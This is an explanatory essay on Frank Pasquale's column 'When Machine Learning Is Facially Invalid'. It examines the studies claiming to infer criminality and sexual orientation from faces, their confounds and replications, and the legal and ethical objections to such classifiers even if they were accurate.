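# Frank Pasquale's "When Machine Learning Is Facially Invalid": the case against inferring character from faces

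## What did Pasquale argue, and what was he responding to?

*When Machine Learning Is Facially Invalid* is a three-page column by the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale, published in September 2018 in *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. It is about facial inference, the use of software to infer a person's traits or status, such as criminality or sexual orientation, from an image of their face. Face recognition differs in that it only establishes who the person is. Pasquale argues that better data would fix some of the faults of facial inference but not all of them, and that even a perfectly accurate classifier of criminals would be incompatible with the rule of law.

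Pasquale taught at the University of Maryland's law school when the column appeared, and moved to Cornell in 2023. His best-known book, *The Black Box Society* (2015), is about the secret algorithms that companies use for search, finance and reputation scoring. In the column, he addresses the people who build facial inference systems, and begins by giving them a choice between improving facial inference and shunning it.

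### Physiognomy and the face classifier

Physiognomy is the belief that facial features reveal a person's character, an idea Aristotle entertained and scientists now regard as pseudoscience. Its most influential champion in the study of crime was the Italian physician Cesare Lombroso, who published *Criminal Man* in 1876. Lombroso measured prisoners' skulls and faces and concluded that many offenders were "born criminals", throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution whom an expert could recognise by marks such as a heavy jaw or a sloping forehead. The English prison doctor Charles Goring later compared some 3,000 convicts with soldiers, students and other men outside prison, and reported in 1913 that no such physical type existed. *Physiognomy in the Age of AI* (2023), a chapter on this history, describes how doctors, lawyers and scientists correlated bodily measurements with sexual orientation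 as well as criminality, and used the results to justify a social order with prosperous straight white men at the top.

Software for the same purpose works in a few steps. A computer stores a photograph as a grid of brightness values, so a grey image of 80 by 80 pixels is a list of 6,400 numbers. Face-recognition programs condense such a grid into a shorter list that changes little from one photograph of a person to the next, and they compare lists to see whether two pictures show the same face. Kosinski and Wang, in the author note to their paper *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, explain that facial inference can start from those same numbers. The researcher gathers many faces that already carry a label, such as "convicted" and "not convicted", and an algorithm searches for the combination of numbers that best separates the two groups.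 In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, each number x in the list gets a weight w, and the score of a new face is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)),

where b is a constant and p lies between 0 and 1. Training consists of adjusting the weights until faces with the label score high and the others score low. Somebody must then choose a cut-off. A high one produces few false alarms and many misses, a low one the reverse.

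This procedure doesn't ensure that the score measures the trait named by the label, because the program can use any consistent difference between the two sets of photographs. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos gave an example to The Washington Post in *Terrorist or pedophile?* (2016). A colleague's program distinguished dogs from wolves almost without error, but it was detecting snow, because every wolf in the training photographs stood in snow. Such a difference is called a confound, and much of the dispute over facial inference is about whether the published classifiers detected a trait or a confound.

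### Two studies and a start-up

Pasquale wrote in response to two academic studies and one company. He names neither study in the text and cites both through shortened web links, so they have to be identified from his descriptions. The study on sexual orientation can safely be identified as Wang and Kosinski (2018), which reported that software could tell gay from straight faces much better than human judges could. Pasquale mentions photographs from dating sites, an all-white sample and an attempt to connect the results with hormone levels, all of which fit that paper. He also mentions claims about intelligence, which probably go back to Kosinski's public statements. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell write in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that after the uproar over the paper in the autumn of 2017, Kosinski predicted that algorithms would soon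 also measure intelligence, political orientation and criminal inclination.

The criminality study is almost certainly Wu and Zhang's *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016), which reported that its best classifier separated criminals from non-criminals among Chinese men with about 90 per cent accuracy. Pasquale's description does not match it exactly. He writes of a database of prisoners' faces, whereas Wu and Zhang used ordinary identity photographs, and 330 of their 730 "criminals" were suspects whom the Chinese police had listed as wanted. Wu and Zhang had presented the work as a test of physiognomy, and critics treated it as such. *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, by Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov, placed such studies in the lineage of scientific racism. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang regretted the term,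 which they had chosen as the nearest English equivalent of *mian xiang xue*, a Chinese folk practice, and said they strongly opposed any practical use of their methods.

Faception, an Israeli start-up, had no such reservations about use and offered software meant to pick out terrorists and paedophiles, along with extroverts, geniuses and great poker players. Boing Boing's *Machine learning hucksters invent an AI racist uncle that predicts your personality* (2018) quotes the company's pitch to find dangerous people "unknown to the authorities" from the image alone. Shai Gilboa, its chief executive and chief ethics officer, told The Washington Post that DNA determines personality and that the face reflects it. He expected governments to combine the results with other sources and promised never to release the classifiers for negative traits to the general public. Faception said it already had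 a contract with a homeland security agency, worth $750,000 according to Popular Science, in *Start up is selling AI that claims to identify terrorists*.

The public evidence for the product was thin. Gilboa claimed 80 per cent accuracy for certain traits and pointed to a poker tournament with 50 amateur players. He said Faception had picked four of them in advance as the best, and two of the four reached the final three. A blind draw of four names would do as well about once in seventy tries, so the result is striking if the report is accurate. But it is a single event, reported by the seller, and the organiser shared investors with Faception. Even if the 80 per cent figure were correct, the system would be useless for finding terrorists. Suppose a city of a million people contains ten terrorists and the classifier errs on a fifth of each group. It would flag eight of the terrorists and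 about 200,000 other people. Popular Science took the figure to mean that one in five people flagged would be innocent, which greatly understates the problem.

### Internal critiques and objections of principle

This kind of arithmetic counts against Faception only as long as its error rate stays high. Pasquale wanted to know what would remain of the case against facial inference if the errors went away. His column therefore separates objections that better data or methods could in principle meet, which he calls "internal critiques", from objections that would stand even if the classifier were accurate. He has no collective name for the second kind, which can be called "objections of principle". The course website Calling Bullshit offers a typical internal critique in its case study of Wu and Zhang, which looks for the fault in their training images. Others had raised objections of principle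 before Pasquale. *Hide your face?* (2016), a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, dismissed Faception's product as snake oil but added that it would be ethically problematic even if it worked, since a face stays the same whether or not its owner has committed a crime.

Pasquale's column begins with the internal critiques. One concerns the direction of cause and effect. Prison may age people, alter their habitual expressions or expose them to broken noses and lost teeth, and a classifier that detects these marks has detected imprisonment. Pasquale compares this to inferring a broken bone from a plaster cast. Another is that photographs of prisoners show only the offenders who were caught and jailed, who are not a random sample of all offenders. The sexual-orientation study may have picked up how gay and straight people of a certain time and place chose to present themselves on dating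 sites, through choices such as glasses, facial hair, make-up and smiles. Pasquale concludes that researchers may report that a classifier sorts the faces in its own dataset, but should not claim that it classifies people in general until they know how the people in the dataset relate to the wider population.

Pasquale raises one further objection under the same heading, though it doesn't quite fit there. If the police watch people who resemble the faces in the training set, they will find more crime among those people, and the new arrests will seem to confirm the classifier. He takes the parallel from predictive policing, in which departments use past arrest data to decide where to send officers and so return to the neighbourhoods they have always policed most heavily. A better training set would not remove this feedback loop, because the loop begins only when someone acts on the predictions.

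The rest of the column, including all the objections of principle, falls under its only other sub-heading, "The Importance of Explainability". Pasquale begins with a practical point. An overburdened court might use software to prioritize the petitions that most resemble successful ones from the past. If conditions have changed since, the ranking will mislead, and nobody will notice unless the system can show which words or phrases led to it. Here explanation is a tool for catching errors, and its absence is a fault that engineers could fix. Pasquale then argues that nobody would mind if an inscrutable program found diamonds by scanning the surface of a mountain, because a mountain, unlike a person, has no right to "a well-reasoned account of suspicion". From this point on, he treats explanation as something the authorities owe to the people they classify, whether or not it improves the results.

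Pasquale's most original step may be to ask what would follow if researchers addressed only the internal critiques. They would need more representative data, and fully representative data would mean something like a universal database of the faces of all criminals, or of all gay people, with health, education and environmental records attached. Fixing bad facial inference this way would require much more surveillance. Pasquale also doubts that it would produce the science its advocates hope for. He appeals to reflexivity, the effect of social science on the social reality it claims only to describe. People, unlike minerals, may change when they are classified.

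Pasquale then raises objections of principle, mostly about criminal law. A classifier that "works" will reinforce the patterns of exclusion that made certain features predictive, and it will burden people for something they mostly cannot control. If there is no causal link between faces and crime, a policy based on the correlation alone is "creepy", and if there is one, the state gains a reason to manage its citizens' faces. Even a perfect classifier would not meet the standard, which Pasquale takes from the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez, that authorities must plausibly explain why they suspect someone. He concludes that the computing power and talent that would go into classifying people would be better used to make "the natural world tractable to human ends".

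### How firmly Pasquale puts it

The column is more guarded than a summary of its conclusions suggests. Near the start, Pasquale grants that better and more representative data could save facial inference from its "worst tendencies". He then says that some research programmes are best not pursued, and that "this might be one of them". He uses the phrase "to the extent" eight times in three pages, usually to make a claim conditional. He says only that the sexual-orientation study "may have merely picked up on" self-presentation.

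He grows firmer towards the end. He calls false positives due to appearance "intolerable" in criminal law, and writes that the dilemma over causation "counsels against further work in the area". But his closing advice is conditional. He recommends moving the effort elsewhere "in the absence of a right of explanation", that is, as long as people have no legal claim to learn how a system has profiled them. He had in mind the right that European regulators were then developing under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. He doesn't say whether he would accept some facial inference where such a right existed.

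The title fits the stronger half of Pasquale's argument, his objections of principle. In American constitutional law, an "as-applied" challenge objects to a statute's use in one case, while a "facial" challenge objects to the statute itself. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court held that most facial challenges succeed only if the challenger shows that no set of circumstances exists in which the law would be valid. Pasquale does not explain his pun, but a lawyer would probably compare his internal critiques to as-applied challenges, since they allow that a better study is possible, and his objections of principle to facial ones. On a strict reading, the title would then overstate his case, because he never tries to show that every inference from a face is illegitimate. He objects to methods that cross from objective analysis into moral judgement, and he does not discuss,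 for instance, the diagnosis of illness from facial features. The word "When" in the title is consistent with this narrower claim, since it implies that only some machine learning is facially invalid.

### The column among Pasquale's other works

Pasquale had repeatedly called for explanation in his earlier writing. In *The Black Box Society*, he demanded it of companies that rank and score people by undisclosed means. For the example of the court petitions, he cites "Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviourism", an article about using machine learning to predict legal outcomes that he and Glyn Cashwell published in the *University of Toronto Law Journal* in January 2018.

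Pasquale returned to facial analysis in "Machines Judging Humans", the fifth chapter of *New Laws of Robotics* (2020). The book proposes four rules for AI and robotics. The first, according to a review, Drone Wars' *Humans First* (2021), is that such systems should complement professionals, not replace them. According to a student's course slides, Chen's *Pasquale Chapters 5-6* (2021), the chapter covers the same topics as the column (sexual orientation, intelligence, criminal features, and correlation versus causation) and adds software that reads emotions at work, such as a tool for identifying disengaged employees. It discusses facial inference alongside other ways machines evaluate people, including credit scoring from social media and China's social credit system. The choice Pasquale put to researchers in 2018 has become a policy choice between making such systems fairer, through regulation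 or technical methods, and banning them. Chen asks the class whether identifying criminals by their faces is wrong because the method rests on correlation and not on cause. Pasquale did object to the reliance on correlation in the column, but the discovery of a cause would have troubled him just as much.

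## Do the studies show what they claim to show?

Pasquale's internal critiques are guesses about what the classifiers had picked up. The published details of the two studies and the attempts to replicate them show that some guesses were better than others.

### Two sets of photographs

Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 and labelled 730 of the men criminal. They cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, removed the colour and evened out the brightness. They trained four kinds of classifier and tested each by ten-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. The most accurate classifier, a convolutional neural network (a program that learns its own visual features from the pixels), classified 89.51 per cent of the men correctly. Labelling every man non-criminal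 would have been correct for 61 per cent.

Pasquale suggests that prison may alter faces, but this is unlikely to account for much of the study's result. The pictures were not mugshots, and Wu and Zhang left out anyone with facial scars or other marks. The 330 wanted suspects were presumably still at large. The paper doesn't say when the pictures were taken, so prison may have aged some of the other 400.

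His point that convicts do not represent offenders holds up better. A conviction depends on whom the police catch and whom the courts believe, and faces may influence both. Calling Bullshit cites evidence that juries convict unattractive defendants more often, and suggests that the classifier may have learned which facial features make a man more likely to be convicted. In their reply to critics, Wu and Zhang admitted that taking convictions as the truth about who is criminal had been "a serious oversight". They added that statistical methods can correct for faulty labels, but these methods require some information about how the labels are wrong, and there is no record of the offenders the police never caught.

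The worst fault is in the sources of the photographs. The police had published or supplied all the criminals' pictures, while Wu and Zhang gathered the others from the web. They explained in the reply that most of the web pictures were portraits that organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had taken for their websites. Anything that distinguishes a company portrait from a government identity photograph would therefore also distinguish the "non-criminals" from the "criminals". Social class may be one such difference. Wu and Zhang had no data on it, apologised for not controlling for it, and guessed that doing so would lower accuracy.

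Wu and Zhang did run checks, but the main one could not have exposed this fault. They gave the photographs random labels, retrained the classifiers, and saw accuracy fall to 48 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. This is good evidence against overfitting, in which a program fits noise in its training examples. But random labels also break the link between label and source, so a classifier that relied entirely on the source would also have fallen to chance. Wu and Zhang concluded that only "intrinsic separability" could explain their results. They had shown that the two sets of photographs could be told apart, which is a much weaker claim than that criminals' faces can be told apart from other people's.

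In a revised version of the paper, Wu and Zhang added random noise to the images to mask any traces of particular cameras. The network's accuracy fell to 76.88 per cent at the highest noise level. Classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth lost just two to six percentage points, so camera traces cannot fully explain the results. But those points also move when a person changes expression.

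Calling Bullshit based its rival explanation on this fact. Wu and Zhang had reported that in the criminals' pictures the upper lip was on average 23.4 per cent more curved, the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 19.6 per cent smaller, and the inner corners of the eyes were 5.6 per cent closer together. A smile straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth, so the first two differences would be expected if the men were smiling faintly in the company portraits but not in the police pictures. Smiling does not explain the difference in the eyes, and Calling Bullshit had only six sample photographs and some composite images as evidence. Wu and Zhang answered that they had controlled for smiling, and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the composites even when prompted, only faces that looked "somewhat more relaxed". This answer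 does little to defend the study, because a relaxed look is also an expression and has nothing to do with the structure of a face.

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed how easily a difference between sources can produce such figures. They took 1,721 mugshots from an American government collection and 1,721 pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs from the web. They labelled the mugshots criminal and the others non-criminal, and trained a simple classifier on 60 per cent of the images. It classified 95.86 per cent of the remaining images correctly. They then ran it on 689 portraits from a third collection, FERET, in which they expected almost nobody to have a criminal record, and it labelled 63 per cent of them criminal.

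Their main target was a 2020 study by Hashemi and Hall, who reported 97 per cent accuracy from similarly mismatched collections and later agreed to retract the study. The experiment doesn't prove that Wu and Zhang's network worked the same way, since their photographs were more alike, but it supports Pasquale's advice not to generalise from a single dataset. Wu and Zhang came closest to an outside test when they photographed ten male students four times each. They reported that the classifiers' results were consistent in more than 83 per cent of cases, but they didn't report how many of the students were classified as criminals.

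Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any study in which images with different labels come entirely from different sources. They suggest that a more convincing design would use identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph.

Bowyer and colleagues also doubt that the task makes sense. Suppose there are five photographs of one man, taken before he ever thought of crime, after he decided to commit one, after he committed it, during his sentence and after his release. If all five deserve the label "criminal", then criminals are born and their faces show it. If only the later ones do, then an intention, an act or a verdict must have changed his face. Laws also differ, so an act such as using cannabis may be a crime in one American state and not in the next. They conclude that no general criminality classifier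 is possible. Their argument works against a program meant to identify criminals, but less well against one that only estimates risk. Such a program could use age and sex, which show in a face, because young men commit more crimes than old women.

### The odds that a flagged man is an offender

The arithmetic that counts against Faception also counts against a criminality classifier, as Wu and Zhang themselves pointed out. They accused their critics of ignoring the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait. They assumed that the classifier detects 89 per cent of criminals, wrongly flags 7 per cent of other men, and works in a population of which 0.36 per cent are criminals. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that a flagged man is an offender:

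P(criminal | flagged) = (0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.0439.

Among 100,000 men, 360 would be criminals. The classifier would flag about 320 of them, along with about 6,975 of the 99,640 others. Only 4.39 per cent of the flagged men would be criminals, and Wu and Zhang hoped this figure would put their critics "at ease".

The method is sound but the base rate is doubtful. Wu and Zhang took 0.36 per cent from China's crime rate. A crime rate normally counts offences recorded in a year across the whole population, including women and children, whereas their classifier was supposed to recognise men who had ever been criminals. The result depends heavily on the base rate. If 5 per cent of adult men had a conviction, the same error rates would give a chance of about 40 per cent that a man classified as a criminal was one. The error rates come from the mismatched photographs,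 so they are probably too low.

### Sexual orientation and the meaning of 91 per cent

Wang and Kosinski avoided Wu and Zhang's worst fault by taking their gay and straight faces from the same American dating site. They ran 35,326 images through VGG-Face, a neural network that other researchers had built to recognise people. It turns each face into a list of 4,096 numbers. Wang and Kosinski condensed the list and trained separate logistic regressions on it for men and women.

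They reported the results as AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen gay person a higher score than a randomly chosen straight person. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With one image per person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women, and with five images it was 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges who saw single images had an AUC of 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

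An AUC of 0.91 means that, given one gay and one straight person, the classifier would score the gay person higher 91 per cent of the time. The general population does not come in such pairs, so the figure is not the share of people the classifier would label correctly. Kosinski and Wang give an example in their author note. Among 1,000 men of whom 70 are gay, a classifier with an AUC of 0.91 would find 47 gay men among the 100 with the highest scores. Labelling those 100 men gay would produce 53 false alarms and 23 misses, or 76 errors, while labelling everyone straight would produce only 70. The classifier still does far better than chance, since a random draw of 100 men would contain about seven gay men, and nine of its ten highest scorers would be gay. However, Kosinski and Wang blur the distinction themselves when they compare their model's "accuracy of 91%", which is an AUC, with the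 93 per cent of people one would label correctly by calling everybody straight.

### Face or photograph?

Pasquale suspected that the classifier had picked up how people present themselves on dating sites. Wang and Kosinski had several answers. The classifier did about as well on a separate sample of Facebook pictures. VGG-Face was designed to recognise the same person across different photographs, so it should favour permanent features over temporary ones. And the outline of the face, which people can't easily change, was enough on its own to give an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. Gay men tended to have narrower jaws and longer noses than straight men, and lesbians tended to have larger jaws than straight women. They connected these differences with the theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and face shape.

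Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that Facebook users also choose their own pictures. They cite an earlier study in which people identified gay men from social-media photographs with about 58 per cent accuracy, but only 52 per cent when the men's friends had posted the pictures. VGG-Face also picks up passing features. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, had trained a classifier on its output that told happy from neutral expressions 92 per cent of the time. The apparent shape of a face also depends on the camera angle. A picture from below enlarges the chin and shortens the nose, and one from above does the opposite. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues thought that straight men tend to photograph themselves from below and straight women from above, which would produce the differences in shape even if hormones had no effect.

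Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also surveyed 8,000 Americans about their habits. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women, gay men and women wore glasses more often than their straight counterparts, and young straight men were more likely than young gay men to have beards. Answers to seven yes-or-no questions, about matters such as make-up, hair length and working outdoors, identified the lesbian in a pair of women 70 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the classifier using one photograph. They gave no such figure for men, on whom the classifier did better, and the survey shows only that grooming could explain the classifier's results.

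In *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, Leuner (2018) tested some of these explanations with 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. With one image per person, his version of the classifier reached an AUC of 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women. It did almost as well for men when he balanced the groups for facial hair and glasses. He found only weak correlations (at most 0.16) between sexual orientation and the angle of the head. This counts against the camera-angle theory, but not decisively, because he had already discarded every picture with the head tilted more than ten degrees up or down.

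Leuner also tested his models on portraits of Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors, who had changed their glasses, make-up, facial hair and camera angle to look stereotypically gay or straight. Each model gave each person the same label in both photographs. Leuner put the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 512, but the test used only six photographs of three people, and the calculation treats the models as independent coin tosses. A model that called nearly everyone straight would also have produced matching labels.

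Leuner's most revealing result came from blurring each picture into a five-by-five grid of coloured squares. No feature of the face is recognisable in these grids, yet he still obtained an AUC of 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women. He did not know the cause, which might be skin tone, make-up, lighting or the way a website compresses its images.

The last possibility is serious, because Leuner's sources were badly unbalanced. All his straight subjects came from one general dating site. That site had too few gay users, so he added a site for gay men and another for lesbians, which supplied about nine-tenths of the photographs of gay people he collected. A classifier could have done well by recognising which website a photograph came from, much as Wu and Zhang's could have done by recognising which photographs came from the police. His results also differ from the original study's in ways that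 are hard to explain if both classifiers had found the same biological signal. His classifier worked better on women, while Wang and Kosinski's worked better on men. The outline of the face was among the best predictors in the original study but among the worst in his.

Kosinski and Wang list Leuner's study as a successful replication, along with Dawei Wang (2022), *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*. Dawei Wang, who is not Kosinski's co-author Yilun Wang, masked all but a thin border of background in photographs from a dating site. The border alone predicted sexual orientation better than chance, and so did the average brightness of each color (red, green and blue) in a picture. He also found that gay men uploaded brighter images than straight men.

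Whether this counts as a replication depends on what Wang and Kosinski had claimed. Both later studies support the claim that software can often infer sexual orientation from the photographs people post. Dawei Wang even considers the threat to privacy worse than it seemed, because blurring or masking one's face does not remove the information. But the same findings weaken the claim that the shape of the face reveals sexual orientation, since they show how much a classifier can learn without a visible face. Kosinski and Wang fall back on the first claim when they argue that the danger to gay people would remain even if every difference came from grooming and fashion. That is a fair point about privacy, but in making it they concede most of what Pasquale had suspected about the science.

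The secrecy about sources makes the question harder to settle, because outsiders cannot check how the unnamed dating site processed its pictures or who used it. *Amateurs, dilettantes, hacks, cowboys, clones* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, called the failure to name the site probably the paper's biggest fault and suggested that photo filters might explain some of the differences. Kosinski had told The Economist that the omission was deliberate.

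### An unresolved complaint about the data

Gelman later published a more serious accusation in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, based on an analysis from a psychologist who wished to remain anonymous. Wang and Kosinski had removed some users at random to make the gay and straight groups similar in age and size. The complainants put the released data in random order five million times, repeated the removal each time, and always got between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men, while the published paper has 3,947. For lesbians the range was 3,760 to 3,846, while the paper has 3,441. When the complainants reshuffled a later version of the data and retrained the classifier, every AUC was below 0.57.

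The order in which people appear in a dataset should make little difference to a sound result, so something went wrong in either the original study or the reshuffling. Reshuffling has to keep each person's label with that person's face data. If the two are in separate tables and a program shuffles only one, the labels no longer match the faces, and the AUC will fall towards 0.5 even if the original work was good. Gelman's post does not settle whether this happened. He had not examined the raw data or run the code, and he doubted the complainants' view that deliberate ordering of the data was "the only viable conclusion". The released files also differ from the originals, because Wang and Kosinski removed some variables and added a little noise to protect the people in them, though that should not have had so large an effect.

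Wang and Kosinski do not seem to have answered the complaint in public. Their data and code are online, so someone could determine whether it is right. Until then, the complaint is a reason to treat the figures of 0.81 and 0.71 with caution, but not to discard them.

### A weak signal in the laboratory

A cleaner test would use photographs that the researchers take themselves, under the same conditions for everyone. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) did this for political orientation, with laboratory photographs of 591 people. A facial recognition algorithm's predictions correlated with the subjects' political orientation at r = .22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

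This correlation is weak, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in political orientation (0.22 squared). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, an algorithm this accurate would correctly identify the more conservative of two random people about 57 per cent of the time. The correlation also doesn't show that politics is inborn. Kosinski and Wang list several ways in which faces and traits might become linked. Character may gradually shape the face, people's reactions to someone's looks may shape that person's character, or a third factor such as hormones or upbringing may affect both.

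Differences in camera angle, lighting and choice of picture, which seriously weaken the earlier studies, cannot easily explain a result obtained under laboratory conditions. Someone who objects to facial inference only because the data are bad cannot use that objection against a study with reasonably good data. They could still object that the signal is weak, but better methods might one day strengthen it.

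## Would a perfectly accurate classifier still be wrong?

Suppose better methods strengthened the signal until a program could pick out every criminal from a photograph and never flag anyone else. Pasquale allows for this "miracle" in half a sentence, and his column gives several reasons to resist even a working classifier. These reasons are independent, so rejecting some of them doesn't refute the rest.

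### Accurate by what measure?

Nobody can observe criminality directly, so researchers have to check a classifier against records of arrests or convictions. Once police rely on the classifier, the feedback loop Pasquale describes will distort those records.

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 men have differently shaped faces, and each group contains 50 offenders. The police watch group A twice as closely as group B, and catch 40 per cent of the offenders in A but only 20 per cent in B. The records then list 20 offenders from A and 10 from B, so A looks twice as criminal. A classifier that flagged exactly these 30 men would agree perfectly with the records but miss 70 of the 100 offenders. If the police then divided their attention according to the records, they would keep watching A twice as closely, and the records would keep showing twice as many offenders in A.

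It can also get worse. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled an officer who patrols one of two areas each day. Their model is an urn with balls of two colours, one for each area. The officer draws a ball to decide where to go, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the patrol uncovers a crime. If the urn holds n_A and n_B balls, and a visit uncovers a crime with probability λ_A or λ_B, the chance that the next new ball belongs to area A is

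n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

Suppose the crime rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. When 60 per cent of the balls belong to B, about 62 per cent of new balls will also belong to B, so B's share tends to grow. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run the officer goes only to B. If the two rates are equal, the patrols settle at a random split that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, and the officer never learns that the areas have the same crime rate.

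A defender of prediction can reply that this is a counting error that can be corrected. In the invented example, dividing each group's number of recorded offenders by how intensely the group is watched removes the difference. Ensign and colleagues also showed that changing the input data stops the runaway loop in their model. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but do not remove it.

The feedback loop is also older than machine learning. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback both in predictive systems and in the traditional practice of sending officers to known hot spots. The predictive systems were on average fairer and more accurate over that period, but their bias grew faster and in some cases led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods.

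Such corrections would be harder to make for faces than for places. The victim of a burglary can tell the police where it happened but often not what the burglar looked like, so there would be few independent reports to check the arrests against. Even so, the feedback loop shows only that a classifier's accuracy would be hard to establish, not that an accurate classifier would be wrong.

Reflexivity is an objection in principle only when the prediction changes people and not just the records. Suppose employers rejected every man the software flagged, and some of these men turned to crime because they could not find work. The classifier would become more accurate because its use had harmed them, so its accuracy would not justify using it.

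### Features that people cannot control

Pasquale also appeals to what he calls a fundamental ethical commitment of criminal justice, that people should not be "held responsible or harmed based on features they cannot control". People mostly cannot control their faces, so the police should not use faces to decide whom to watch. He counts even a greater chance of surveillance as a harm.

Fingerprints are a difficulty for this principle, because nobody chooses them, yet few people object when the police use them to identify a burglar. The law on race suggests how they differ from facial inference. *Plausible Cause* (Brennan-Marquez, 2017) describes how American appeals courts have let the police take race into account when a witness has described a suspect. One of the same courts said that the police could not use an established profile of criminality based on race. A fingerprint or a witness's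 description connects a person to a particular act, whereas facial inference, like a racial profile, makes a type of person suspect whether or not there has been an act.

This suggests that the criminal law should respond to what people do, which is a narrower principle than Pasquale's. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime merely to be addicted to narcotics. Outside the criminal law, governments often burden people for things beyond their control. They quarantine people with infectious diseases and forbid children to drive, and neither measure implies blame. A ban on all harm based on unchosen features would be too broad, because it would rule out measures like these.

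Whether surveillance is a harm of the relevant kind is also debatable. American police generally need no grounds for suspicion to watch someone in a public place, though they do need grounds to stop or search them. Much depends on whether the perfect classifier detects past crimes or predicts future ones. If it detected only people who had already committed crimes, no innocent person would attract extra surveillance, and the guilty would be watched because of their own conduct. If it predicted crimes, the people it flagged might have done nothing yet. Pasquale's argument is strong against prediction but much weaker against detection. He writes of "potential criminals" and of a "propensity to criminality", so he probably had prediction in mind.

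### Does the double bind cover every case?

Pasquale notes that a rule based on faces would give people a reason to diet or have plastic surgery, which he finds bizarre because nothing suggests that a new face makes anyone more law-abiding. He calls the resulting dilemma a "double bind". Without evidence that face shape affects crime, a policy based on the correlation subjects people to an "alien, non-human intelligence". If changing people's faces did make them less likely to offend, the state could use this knowledge for "exceptionally intense and granular social control".

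Goldenfein (2019), in *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, supports the complaint about correlation with history. Researchers have proposed genetic, evolutionary and social explanations for a link between face and character, but none is generally accepted. In Goldenfein's account, the lack of a theory has helped the experiments continue, because researchers are content with "correlations entirely unpinned from theoretical accountability". But relying on correlation is not always sinister. Insurers use it to set premiums, and few drivers ask for a causal explanation of why their postcode matters. Pasquale's complaint therefore succeeds only if criminal suspicion in particular requires a reason beyond correlation.

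The other half of the dilemma rests on the assumption that a causal explanation would turn the face into a means of controlling behaviour. That is true only if the face itself influences conduct, for instance because employers reject men who look threatening. It is not true if a common cause affects both face and conduct. Heavy drinking in pregnancy, for example, can cause fetal alcohol syndrome, which thins a child's upper lip, shortens the openings of the eyes and often impairs impulse control. If the syndrome made some offences more likely, the link between face and crime would be real and explicable, but surgery on the lip would not prevent those offences. A sensible government would try to reduce drinking in pregnancy and support the children affected.

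Pasquale's dilemma leaves out this case, although elsewhere in the column he imagines a new physiognomy that traces such correlations to "common genetic or environmental factors". Brennan-Marquez is much more hopeful about causes. He imagines a police tool that, unknown to its users, relies on a link between coffee and white-collar crime. If caffeine did weaken impulse control, he writes, the public would want to know, perhaps to regulate it or warn young people. He cites research on lead paint and crime as a real parallel. He sees the chance of such discoveries as a reason to demand explanations.

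Pasquale could answer that control would shift from the face to the cause, and that a state that monitored pregnant women's drinking would be intrusive enough. This fear is reasonable, but it depends on what governments would do with the knowledge. The double bind is better read as a political warning than as proof that every possible finding would be harmful.

### Suspicion needs a reason

Pasquale expressly applies one argument, taken from Brennan-Marquez, to a system with 100 per cent accuracy. Its legal basis is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and requires "probable cause" for a warrant. Brennan-Marquez imagines a Contraband Detector, software that uses more than a hundred variables to find homes containing illegal weapons. It is right 80 per cent of the time but displays only an address. Should a judge sign a warrant if the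 police present only that address and the success rate?

He thinks accuracy would not be enough for probable cause, which requires plausibility as well as, or even instead of, probability. An inference is probable if it is likely to be true. It is plausible if it would explain the observed facts well compared with the alternatives. An inference can be plausible without being probable. For example, a lanky eighteen-year-old with heart palpitations may reasonably wonder whether he has Marfan's syndrome, a connective tissue disorder that lengthens the limbs. The diagnosis would explain both facts, yet it is improbable, since only two or three people in 10,000 have the disorder.

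Suppose that 80 per cent of homes using ten times the normal amount of electricity contain drug factories. A drug factory is then the probable explanation for any such home's usage, but the occupant might also be a keen cook or run a computer server. A judge can't compare these explanations from the meter reading alone. The judge must know which facts led to the suspicion and how, and must have enough facts to support more than one explanation.

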